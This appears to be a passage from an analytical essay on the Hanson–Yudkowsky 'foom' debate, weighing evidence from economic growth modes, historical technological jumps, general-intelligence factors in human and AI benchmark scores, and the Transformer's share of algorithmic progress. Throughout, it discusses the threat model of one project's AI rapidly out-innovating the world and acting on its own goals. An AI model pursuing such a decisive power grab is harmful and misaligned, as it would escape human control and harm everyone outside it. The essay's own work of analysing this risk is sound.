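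Hanson defended premise 4 at greater length in *Irreducible Detail* (2014). He listed fields in which good general theories imply that simple, inexpensive theories will never predict most of the details. In thermodynamics, learning the precise state of a physical system takes very large resources. In finance, predicting the returns of particular assets must usually cost more than it earns, because the ability would be worth so much. Code-breakers need to know many specific things about particular codes and their weaknesses. Hanson argued that intelligence belongs on this list. If most of its value comes from accumulating many expensive parts, there may be no powerful theory whose discovery would give the first project an overwhelming advantage. He called this his main reason for being sceptical about foom.

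The comparison has a weakness, since most of Hanson's examples concern what people can predict, whereas an AI project has to build something that works. A gardener can grow a tree without predicting the shape of every leaf. Similarly, researchers choose a network and a training method, and computers then fill in billions of details that nobody understands. Intelligence could depend on a vast amount of detail and still be easy to obtain, given a good enough method for acquiring it.

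Hanson also argued on economic grounds that, among competing software firms, most ways of improving a module cost more than the profit they would bring. But if AI systems made research far cheaper, thousands of small improvements might become worth making at about the same time. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects something similar. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI now excels, where great persistence yields many results that were within easy reach. Such progress needs no master theory and no single place to improve intelligence, so Hanson could be right about both and AI progress could still accelerate sharply.

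### The version in *The Age of Em*

Hanson restated the argument in *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a future economy of brain emulations. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In the scenario Hanson attacks, a small team finds a big innovation in AI architecture, which quickly leads the team to several related ones. Within days to months, its AI controls more than the rest of the world economy. Hanson said this looked suspiciously like a comic book plot, with a super-villain in a hidden laboratory.

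This version fills a gap in premise 2. In 2014 Hanson considered only innovation, but a project could also grow by stealing, and then it might not have to out-innovate anyone. The 2016 scenario therefore has the AI become better than the rest of the world at some combination of theft and innovation. Hanson replied that everyone else, including other AIs, would be working to protect themselves. This reply is reasonable if the other AIs are nearly as capable, but that is part of what the two sides dispute.

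He then listed fifteen objections in a single paragraph. Several repeat the points about architecture, hardware and modules, and others concern how humans came to differ from other primates. Four are about the economics of research:

- Research may be underfunded, but not vastly so.
- Most economic progress does not come from basic research.
- Most progress in research does not come from a few geniuses.
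- Intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other tasks.

These claims go further than the 2014 premises because they would weaken a worldwide explosion as well as a local one. If extra intelligence helps research only modestly more than it helps sales, for example, filling every laboratory with brilliant machines would speed up progress less than Good's argument suggests. Hanson gave almost no argument for the claims beyond a few citations. One reader complained that the cited works support much weaker claims than Hanson's unqualified ones, and Muehlhauser, who called Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea, agreed.

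Another reader, J Storrs Hall, shared Hanson's doubts about foom but expected a different feedback loop, driven by investment. Once AI started to work, money and talent would pour in, and the faster results would attract still more money. He compared this to aviation, which had almost no funding before 1910 but had scheduled international flights by the end of the 1920s. Hall's loop has described the years since he wrote well, and it gives no single project an advantage.

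### How lumpy innovation is

By 2018 Hanson was framing the question in terms of lumpiness. Innovation is lumpy if most of its value comes from a few large advances, so a team that finds one can jump far ahead. He thought research on innovation clearly showed that most of the value usually comes from many small advances, and he saw no sign that AI was different. As a counterexample, Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded all human knowledge of the board game Go and then played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, but that two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

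He also proposed using citations to test whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy. In most disciplines, dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives much the same distribution. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few papers should receive a larger share of its citations than in other fields. Hanson expected that they would not. But he soon noticed that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field instead of the size of its advance. The best paper of the year would then receive the same share of citations whether its advance was large or small, so citations would not show how lumpy progress was.

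In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson distinguished the lumpiness of innovation from the lumpiness of tasks. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that advanced AI could consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms, with different services for learning a task and for doing it. Critics doubted this, including Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who argued that deep learning had shown that training one system to do a whole job works better than assembling it from parts. Shah expected separate services to come first and a single general system to outperform them at most tasks later.

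Hanson answered that it is usually more efficient for a company to buy what it needs than to make it, unless the work requires tight coordination. On this view, Marx and others were wrong to expect capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies, and Hanson suspected that people who imagine one unified AI were making a similar mistake. He also called it a vast exaggeration to infer from the machine-learning systems of 2019 that far more capable ones would have little internal structure.

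Shah's expectation about tasks has held up better, since a single network now translates, writes code and proves theorems. But many firms can each own a general system, so Hanson's conclusion depends more on whether one firm makes an advance that the others can't soon match.

### Hanson's view since large language models arrived

The success of ChatGPT did not change Hanson's conclusion. In early 2023 he wrote that foom was logically possible but "crazy far" from prior experience. He said it would require a single small venture to find one extremely potent innovation, keep others from using it during the explosive period, and produce a system that could manage its own enormous internal coordination problems and act on its own goals. He granted that humanity, farming and industry may each have begun with a single underlying innovation. But these were the three biggest innovations in human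 history, and in each case large parts of the world grew together.

He added a more specific condition that March. He wrote that even if programs that predict the next word reached human performance, they could not foom without high competence at designing and testing new system architectures, and that such competence would not guarantee foom. This condition is a useful test of his view because people can look for that ability. AI systems in late 2026 already do a growing part of this work, so the condition is much closer to being met than when he wrote it.

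Hanson's emphasis has moved from software modules towards history and human psychology. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) opposes a moratorium on AI and describes fear of AI as a case of "othering", or treating a group with suspicion because it seems dangerously different. Hanson wrote mainly about cultural change in September and October 2026, but returned to this theme in a post of 25 September called "Don't Other AIs". Explaining why people fear AI doesn't show that the fear is mistaken, so this later theme adds little to the 2014 argument.

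In 2024 Hanson debated the podcaster Liron Shapira, who put the probability of an AI catastrophe at around 50%, while Hanson put it at less than 1%. Hanson still expected the economy's doubling time to fall to perhaps two months, but he held that it is hard for small parts of the world to grow faster than the whole. He said that the spread of innovations matters more for growth than their discovery. Shapira replied that an innovation would spread inside one giant AI in under a millisecond. Shapira was describing an AI that already had more computing power and better algorithms than all of humanity combined. Such speed would be a real advantage and might help that AI stay ahead, but the argument leaves open how a small project would reach that position.

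### How much depends on "in centuries"

Hanson's 2014 remark that software might rival human abilities "in centuries" was badly wrong. Patel notes that in 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2026 an AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, and in the 2024 debate he still thought it could take a hundred years. He measures progress by how many human jobs machines take over, which changes more slowly than what machines can do, but his 2014 remark was about abilities.

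The error counts most against premises 1 and 4. Hanson expected centuries because he thought that ability grows as people slowly add and refine modules, with no shortcut through a better design. Since the answer is about a decade, his theory has probably left out something important. He can reply that he always thought hardware drove most software progress, and that developers have since used far more hardware than anyone expected. That would save part of premise 4, but it would mean that a company with enough money for computers can improve thousands of modules without working on each one.

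The requirement to out-innovate the world and the disadvantage of isolation apply at any date. Premise 3, however, depends on the speed of growth, because outsiders benefit from an innovation only after it reaches them. Suppose that takes six months. If the economy doubles every fifteen years, the delay leaves outsiders about 2% behind. If the economy doubles every two months, as Hanson thinks possible, the same delay leaves them with an eighth of what the leader has.

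## How sudden and how local earlier leaps were

In November 2008 Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. In the posts they exchanged that month, the two traced much of this gap to history. Both thought a few past events had transformed the world, but they disagreed about which of these resemble the arrival of AI. For each event, it matters how fast the change was and how small a group gained from it.

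### Three modes of growth

Hanson's main evidence is the long record of economic growth. Nobody measured world output before modern times, so he relied on the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred it from population estimates. This is reasonable for most of history, because most people lived near subsistence and extra output mainly meant extra people. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) fits curves to 54 estimates reaching back two million years. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Hanson was the first to study output, rather than just population, over so long a span. He concluded that the economy has passed through three modes of steady exponential growth, each faster than the last. The table gives his rounded figures from IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008).

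| Mode | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the mode before | Length of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | – | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | a few thousand years |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | a few hundred years |

Elsewhere Hanson rounded the speed-up to a factor of a hundred. Each switch took less time than the economy had previously taken to double, so both were sudden compared with earlier growth.

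If a new mode sped up growth by a similar factor of 60 to 250, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson forecast between a week and a month. The difference probably comes from the curve he preferred in 2000, which gives the industrial mode an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years that the economy has not yet fully reached. He calculated that if the next switch were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from the trend, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

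That preferred curve also describes how abrupt each switch was. It combines the output of an old mode, x, and a new one, y, as

total = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

With a = 1, the total is the sum of the two. When a is large, the total is close to the larger of the two, so the economy's growth rate changes abruptly. When a is near zero, the change is slow. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industry in turn improved farming.

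Three modes provide only two speed-ups to generalise from, and all the data before 10,000 BC rest on two population estimates. When Hanson fitted his preferred curve to the data up to 1900 alone, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold. There may not even be separate modes. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the fast growth of the last two centuries could also be the result of continuous acceleration. Hanson tested the simplest curve of that kind, a hyperbola, but its average error was 10%, against 1.7% for his preferred curve, and it reached infinity in 2004. This is a good reason to reject the hyperbola, but other accelerating curves might do better.

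### Why Hanson expects the gains to spread

Hanson's growth record therefore gives some support to a sudden change, but he thinks it counts against a local one. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) he argued that with each transition to a new mode of growth, the first adopters have gained less of an advantage over everyone else. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, although Western Europe pulled well ahead of outsiders. This suggests that rival AI companies would keep up with the leader, but that people outside the industry could fall behind.

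Hanson gave three reasons for the trend. First, each doubling of the economy now spans fewer generations. At 25 years per generation, a doubling took 10,000 generations in the foraging economy and 36 in the farming economy, and it takes less than one today. If a pioneer's head start lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling, the pioneer's descendants have fewer generations in which to crowd out everyone else. Second, people who can copy an idea can avoid being displaced by those who had it first. Third, trading partners who depend on each other can't easily displace each other.

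Hanson acknowledged that the point about generations depends on how long a generation takes. If a company can copy an AI in an hour, 720 rounds of copying fit into an economic doubling of one month, and AI then looks more like early humanity than like the factory. A reader of the post also questioned the point about copying ideas, arguing that farming and industrial methods were easy to reverse-engineer, whereas an AI's code can stay on its owner's server.

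None of these transitions started with one team, so Hanson also looked for a team that had tried to improve its own tools. He chose the team of Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help build better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare the mouse with a self-improving AI, since Engelbart's tools did not change the researchers' brains. He thought the only past event comparable in scale to the arrival of such an AI was the beginning of life.

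### One species out of many

Human evolution is a much better precedent for a local leap. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) notes that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same gross anatomy. A few hundred thousand generations separate the two species, which is little time for evolution to build complex new organs. Yet humans have been to the Moon, and no other species is close to catching up.

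Yudkowsky infers that better brains did not bring steeply diminishing returns. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, chimpanzees should have had time to get nearly as far as humans. He contrasts intelligence with poison, which millions of species have, but none has poison good enough to dominate the rest. Brain size also supports his inference. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so when a more efficient design evolved, a smaller brain could have kept the same ability. Brains grew instead, which suggests that extra thinking was still worth the energy.

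The winners did not trade with the losers either. In Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue "Surprised by Brains", an imaginary sceptic watches the first humans and predicts that chimpanzees will share in whatever humans achieve, because the two species have 95% of their genome in common and economists teach that trade benefits both sides even when one is worse at everything. The other speaker answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything it could give in return is worth. This is a difficulty for Hanson's point about interdependence, which assumes that the weaker side still has something worth trading for.

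Human evolution is a weaker precedent for speed. Five million years is short beside the 550 million or so for which animal brains have been growing. But on Hanson's figures, the human population doubled only once every quarter of a million years until farming began, so the change took far longer than weeks or even centuries. Yudkowsky bases his case for speed on compounding. He argues that an AI that redesigns itself would get better at doing so, whereas natural selection did not get better at designing brains as brains improved. We can't tell from the fossil record how quickly improvements to software would become harder to find.

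### Whether culture made the difference

In his reply to the dialogue, Hanson argued that a species boundary is an unusually strong barrier to the spread of innovations. A useful change in the human brain could spread only as humans spread, because chimpanzees had no way of acquiring it. Among humans, innovations also spread through imitation and conversation, which limited how far the first group to have them could get ahead. He asked what barrier would stop future innovations from spreading in the same way.

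Hanson returned to human origins in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He read the research as showing that language and cultural evolution came from several modest changes to the brain, with no clear change in its architecture. Once people could learn from one another, discoveries accumulated in whole populations over many generations. On this account, people reached the Moon because they had inherited thousands of years of discoveries, and a person raised alone would have a much smaller mental advantage over a chimpanzee. That would leave no reason to expect a slightly better AI to leap ahead on its own. Hanson said that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence his view.

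Yudkowsky takes seriously the possibility that the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold a species crosses only once, in which case AI could not repeat the gain. But he thinks humans may have only just crossed it, since we pass on skills slowly, through speech and years of schooling, while AIs could copy them directly. He also finds it odd that the printing press seems to have done more for civilisation than writing or speech did, if nearly all the gain came at the start. And he doubts that chimpanzees would ever understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills perfectly from one brain to another.

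The cultural account makes a lone superior mind less of a worry, but a company that runs a million copies of an AI and lets them share what they learn has a population of its own. Hanson's conclusion therefore also requires discoveries to pass between companies. The comparison supports him on this point, at least at the start of a race, because rival developers train similar networks and can use one another's published ideas. In that respect they are more like neighbouring tribes than like humans and chimpanzees.

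### Jumps in individual technologies

The world economy averages over so many inventions that its growth can look smooth even when one technology jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such jumps in 38 trends, from bridge spans to chess ratings. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine takes it to 800. That is a hundred years of progress in five, so the jump counts as 95 years. They classed jumps of at least a hundred years as large, and called a jump robust if they judged it a clear break from the earlier trend.

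They found large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends. Ten events caused them.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
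| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive energy by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

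*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how some earlier leaps came about. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed made no difference to Atlantic crossing times until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first that could was about four times as fast as the best liner. Nuclear weapons drew on a newly discovered source of energy and needed a critical mass of material, and the United States spent an enormous sum on them.

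Few of these jumps gave anyone much power. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion, and the American monopoly ended after four years. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as its size, had an average of 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for other trends. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jumps that large.

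On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 1% per decade. This is better read as a rough ceiling than as an estimate, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, and AI Impacts (2019) says the cases are probably heavily skewed towards large jumps. But some of the trends cover thousands of years and most of the jumps came after 1800, so the rate for modern technology may be higher than the average. A separate count in *a prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It supposes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the share 8%, compared with AI Impacts' 32%.

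An intelligence explosion also wouldn't require a jump of a hundred years, since ten years of AI progress in a few months would qualify. Just over half of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 42% had a robust one. But a ten-year jump would be large in AI, which already improves fast. At the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it would be a gain of 140 points. Grace also noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. A jump in AI ability might therefore mean that faster progress will follow.

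### Choosing what to compare AI with

Much of a forecast about AI depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar, rather than on the details of AI. Comparing AI with farming and industry suggests fast growth shared among many, while comparing it with human evolution suggests that one group could take nearly everything. Comparing it with a typical technology suggests a low chance of any large jump.

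Hanson defends his choice with psychological research on forecasting. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately from the date they finished last year than from a detailed plan, and he thinks detailed stories about AI go wrong in the same way. Yudkowsky answers that this year's shopping is very like last year's, whereas AI differs more from farming than farming does from industry. He adds that everyone who uses the method seems to choose a different class of past events. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, compared AI with the steady improvement of computer chips, while someone in an online discussion grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which have come true.

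Hanson also pointed out that growth economists have tested their concepts on many cases over decades, while Yudkowsky was relying on concepts he had worked out for himself. Hanson proposed a test of Yudkowsky's view that the greatest changes come from a new kind of optimiser, such as natural selection or the human brain with its culture. If that view is right, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did. But if the growth of animal brains counts as the growth mode before foraging, all three sped up growth by similar factors on Hanson's preferred curve, between about 150 and 240. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't thought of farming at all when he was considering major innovations. The test is suggestive, but it compares growth in the size of brains with growth in the size of economies, and it isn't clear that the two belong on one scale.

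Yudkowsky's best argument against extending any of these curves comes from economics. Economists once observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment. When the American central bank tried to exploit it in the 1970s, employers and workers changed their expectations and the trade-off broke down. The economist Robert Lucas concluded that a pattern is a reliable guide only while whatever produces it stays the same. Human brains of roughly constant ability produced every growth rate since farming began, so those rates may not hold once machines do the research. This is a reason to distrust Hanson's forecast of a week to a month, though it does not show whether the true figure is longer or shorter, or how many companies would share in the growth.

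## Whether ability rests on many separate skills or one general skill

Past growth is a poor guide to what happens once machines do the research, so it helps to look at what AI ability consists of. Hanson thought that broad ability needs thousands of good modules and that the architecture joining them seldom matters much. If he is right and a system has 1,000 equally important modules, a team that makes one of them 10% better raises average task ability by only 0.01%. If one learning process produces all the skills instead, improving that process would improve intelligence in general, and one project might find a way to do so first.

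### The general factor in human test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single general intelligence, which he called g. The pattern has held up. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) puts the correlation between verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, at 0.72, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores on intelligence tests. The choice of tests makes little difference to g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites work in which the g from one set of tests correlated above 0.95 with the g from another.

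This statistical factor need not be the general skill that Hanson does without, because it only summarises how scores vary together, which could have more than one cause. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares intelligence with physical strength. People with strong arms usually have strong legs, partly because keen athletes train both and partly because testosterone and steroids build up every muscle, even though training only the arms doesn't strengthen the whole body. The correlation alone doesn't show which of these causes is responsible. The plausibility of foom depends partly on whether something could similarly improve every mental skill at once.

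### Thomson's sampling example

Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman in 1916 that g could appear without any general skill. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes his model, in which each test draws on a sample of many small mental elements, or "bonds", each equally likely to be included. Hanson would call the bonds modules.

Suppose each person has 100 modules whose quality varies independently, so that someone with a good module 1 is no more likely than anyone else to have a good module 2. Each task uses 40 modules picked at random, and a person's score is the sum of their qualities. Any module that one task uses has a 40% chance of being in another task too, so two tasks share about 16 modules. If the quality of each module has variance v, then

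correlation = shared variance / variance of one score = 16v / 40v = 0.4

Scores on any two tasks therefore correlate at about 0.4, even though nobody in the example has a general skill. With twelve such tasks, a single factor would account for about 45% of the variance ((1 + 11 × 0.4) / 12), which is well within the range for human tests.

Hanson made this point in passing in his 2014 post, and he was right that g is no evidence against his view that ability rests on many modules. In this example, improving one module helps with four tasks in ten, but that module makes up only a fortieth of each of those tasks. Raising all the scores a lot would require improving most of the hundred modules.

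Thomson's account is hard to test. As *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains, the correlations would disappear if psychologists could write tests that each measured only one process, but such tests seem impossible to make. Some later versions of the theory allow for a few processes used in nearly every task alongside many specialised ones. Other psychologists think abilities help each other grow, as when a child who reads well learns more mathematics. If so, an explosion might not need a general skill, because a gain in one ability would lead to gains in others.

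Human test scores fit all of these theories. To choose between them, researchers would have to change one thing in a mind and see which abilities improved. They can't easily do this with people, but AI developers routinely do it with their systems.

### The 2017 exchange over AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero was an early case. Previous versions had used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and had learned from the games of human experts. DeepMind replaced the two networks with one that learned only by playing against itself, and after three days it was better than any human. Yudkowsky, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discussed the result in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. He understood Hanson to be saying that rapid gains would be held back by the need for human knowledge built up over centuries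 and for components from many companies, but neither had held AlphaGo Zero back.

Yudkowsky also stressed how quickly Go programs advanced. In about two years, and without any self-improvement, they went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human player. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against this.

Hanson replied that computer scientists had long had simple, general tools that were superhuman at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He expected a system as broad as the world economy to need complicated combinations of many tools, and thought that getting the details of the combination right would matter more than any one tool. He granted that either view would be hard to prove wrong, but thought the best evidence was the complexity of systems that really were broad.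 The human brain was arguably one, and artificial systems would provide more evidence once broad ones existed.

A reader of the exchange who leaned towards Hanson said that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would change their mind. AlphaGo Zero alone couldn't provide this, because a network trained to play Go could do nothing else.

### How much the Transformer mattered

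Language models have since provided much of that record. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, off-the-shelf Transformer with a lot of compute beat many more specialised programs. The Transformer is a network design from 2017 that lets a model draw directly on any earlier part of a text when it predicts the next token. Similar networks, trained on broad data, now do most language, coding and mathematics tasks. The speech-recognition pioneer Frederick Jelinek joked that his system got better every time he fired a linguist, having seen a similar pattern decades earlier.

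Hanson could answer that a trained network does contain the complexity he expected, in its billions of numbers. But training sets those numbers for all the skills together, so no project has to produce the complexity piece by piece.

His claim about architecture is easier to measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that a developer in 2023 could match a 2012 result with 1/22,000 of the compute. The researchers trained small networks and removed known improvements to see how much each had helped. Most of the improvements made training less than twice as efficient. Together, including the Transformer, they made it only 7.9 times as efficient at this scale, although multiplying their separate gains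 would have given 21.7.

They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The Transformer's advantage kept growing with scale, so the researchers extended the two curves to the much larger training runs of 2023.

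| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| A better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares count doublings. A gain of 3,360 times is nearly twelve doublings, of which the Transformer supplied about eight and a half.

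These figures depend on a long extrapolation, since the largest network tested had only 29 million adjustable numbers. The total also falls short of the original 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data may account for some of the gap, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and their study covers only the period before developers began training models to reason at length. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have Transformers. Still, the two largest changes accounted for most of the gain even when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the measured difference between the two curves by a quarter.

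If the estimate is even roughly right, Hanson's premise about architecture needs a large exception. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a 352-fold gain equals about four years of that growth. Hanson expects small advances to supply most of the value of innovation, but in this study one large advance contributed more than all the small ones combined.

The dependence on scale may explain why Hanson never saw anything like this. He left AI research in about 1994, when computers were so weak that even a very good design might have looked only slightly better than its rivals. His observation could have been accurate then and still be a bad guide to what happens with millions of times more compute.

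The Transformer gives only limited support to the case for foom, because its advantage depended on computing power. A small team that had invented it in secret would have gained little at first, and might not have noticed how good it was. Its inventors published it, and this single change of architecture produced a very large gain over several years as companies bought more computers. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large computing budgets benefit most from algorithmic progress.

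The same study shows how one big discovery can easily look like a steady stream of them. Its example is a hypothetical series of ever larger Transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a method in which only part of the network processes each token. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers. A company that kept spending more on compute could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress over LSTMs for years without discovering anything new.

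### Whether benchmark scores move together

Researchers have also repeated Spearman's exercise with AI models instead of people, using benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) as the exams. Epoch AI compared how about fifteen benchmarks ranked the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. For benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68, not much lower than the 0.79 for benchmarks from the same field.

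Several studies have calculated how much of the variance in models' scores a single factor accounts for. Krakauer used major models released up to 2025, and also cites a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac with a far larger sample. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and counted each reasoning setting of a model separately. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses the same leaderboard. Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores for its analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

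| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those made since 2023 | about 50% |

Most of these shares are higher than the 40–60% for people. Zhu also tested how well the factor predicts scores on four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. A model's average on the other eleven benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variance in its score on the one held back. Replacing the average with three separate factors raised this only to 81%. All the benchmarks correlated positively with one another, including one that penalizes made-up answers, though a positive correlation doesn't rule out a strong model that guesses a lot.

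Part of this agreement arises because models improve over time, so one from 2026 does better than one from 2023 at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged four to fourteen because older children have bigger feet and larger vocabularies. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time from each benchmark, the share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu found a fall from 74.5% to 59.6% on a slightly different measure, but with so few models the true change could be anything from a small rise to a fall of about 33 points. A general factor remained in both studies, so improvement over time doesn't fully explain the agreement.

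The average correlation in Zhu's data, before any correction for date, is 0.79. For independent modules to produce this in Thomson's example, each task would have to use about 79 of the 100 modules. Most modules would then help with most tasks, so it would be odd to call them separate skills. But Thomson assumed that the modules vary independently, and in AI they may not. A company with more money can improve a hundred unrelated skills at once, and its models will then beat a poorer company's at all of them.

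Krakauer thinks the general factor has already begun to weaken. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance in scores among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released since September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The second figure comes from only four models. Zhu's larger and later sample still has a dominant factor, though on different benchmarks, so there is little reason yet to believe the factor has weakened.

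Krakauer also examined the correlations that remained after removing the general factor. Scores on hard mathematics still rose and fell with scores on hard science, and school arithmetic with coding, but scores from different groups tended to move in opposite directions. The method itself produces some of this opposition, so it may not mean that models trade one kind of ability for another. If a factor weights five tests about equally, removing it leaves remainders that nearly sum to zero, so their average correlation has to be about −1/4. Krakauer found −0.24. The positive correlations within each group are therefore better evidence of separate skills than the negative ones between groups.

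### Whether developers pay for each skill separately

These correlations could arise in two ways, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, a developer has to work on each ability separately. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of this work. Hanson's premise about modules is right only in a contingent world.

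Epoch AI also found a second, much weaker factor, which hints that a model's skills depend partly on what its developer focuses on. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, which involve carrying out a long job on a computer, but comparatively bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. Epoch AI called the factor "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models had not improved as much at mathematics. The factor was only borderline statistically significant, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

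Developers' spending is more informative. They invest heavily in specialised data and in reinforcement-learning environments for particular industries, where a model practises a job in a simulated workplace and software scores the results. A company that could improve everything through one general ability would have less reason to pay for simulated accounting work. But practising accounting might also make a model better at law, in which case this spending would improve general ability too. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they have never practised, to see whether the scores still follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models have practised.

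If the world is mostly contingent, Epoch AI expects broad progress to continue only while growth and investment let developers keep paying for it. That sounds like Hanson's picture, but it depends on people building most of the training environments and choosing most of the data, as they do now. If AI systems took over this work, the number of skills would matter less than the number of AI workers a company could afford to run.

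### Uneven ability

The other evidence for separate skills comes from what models get wrong. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models as "jagged" because they match experts on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) quotes an example from Stanford's AI Index, in which models that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad still couldn't reliably tell the time. Newer models may no longer have this weakness, since developers often fix such failures soon after learning of them.

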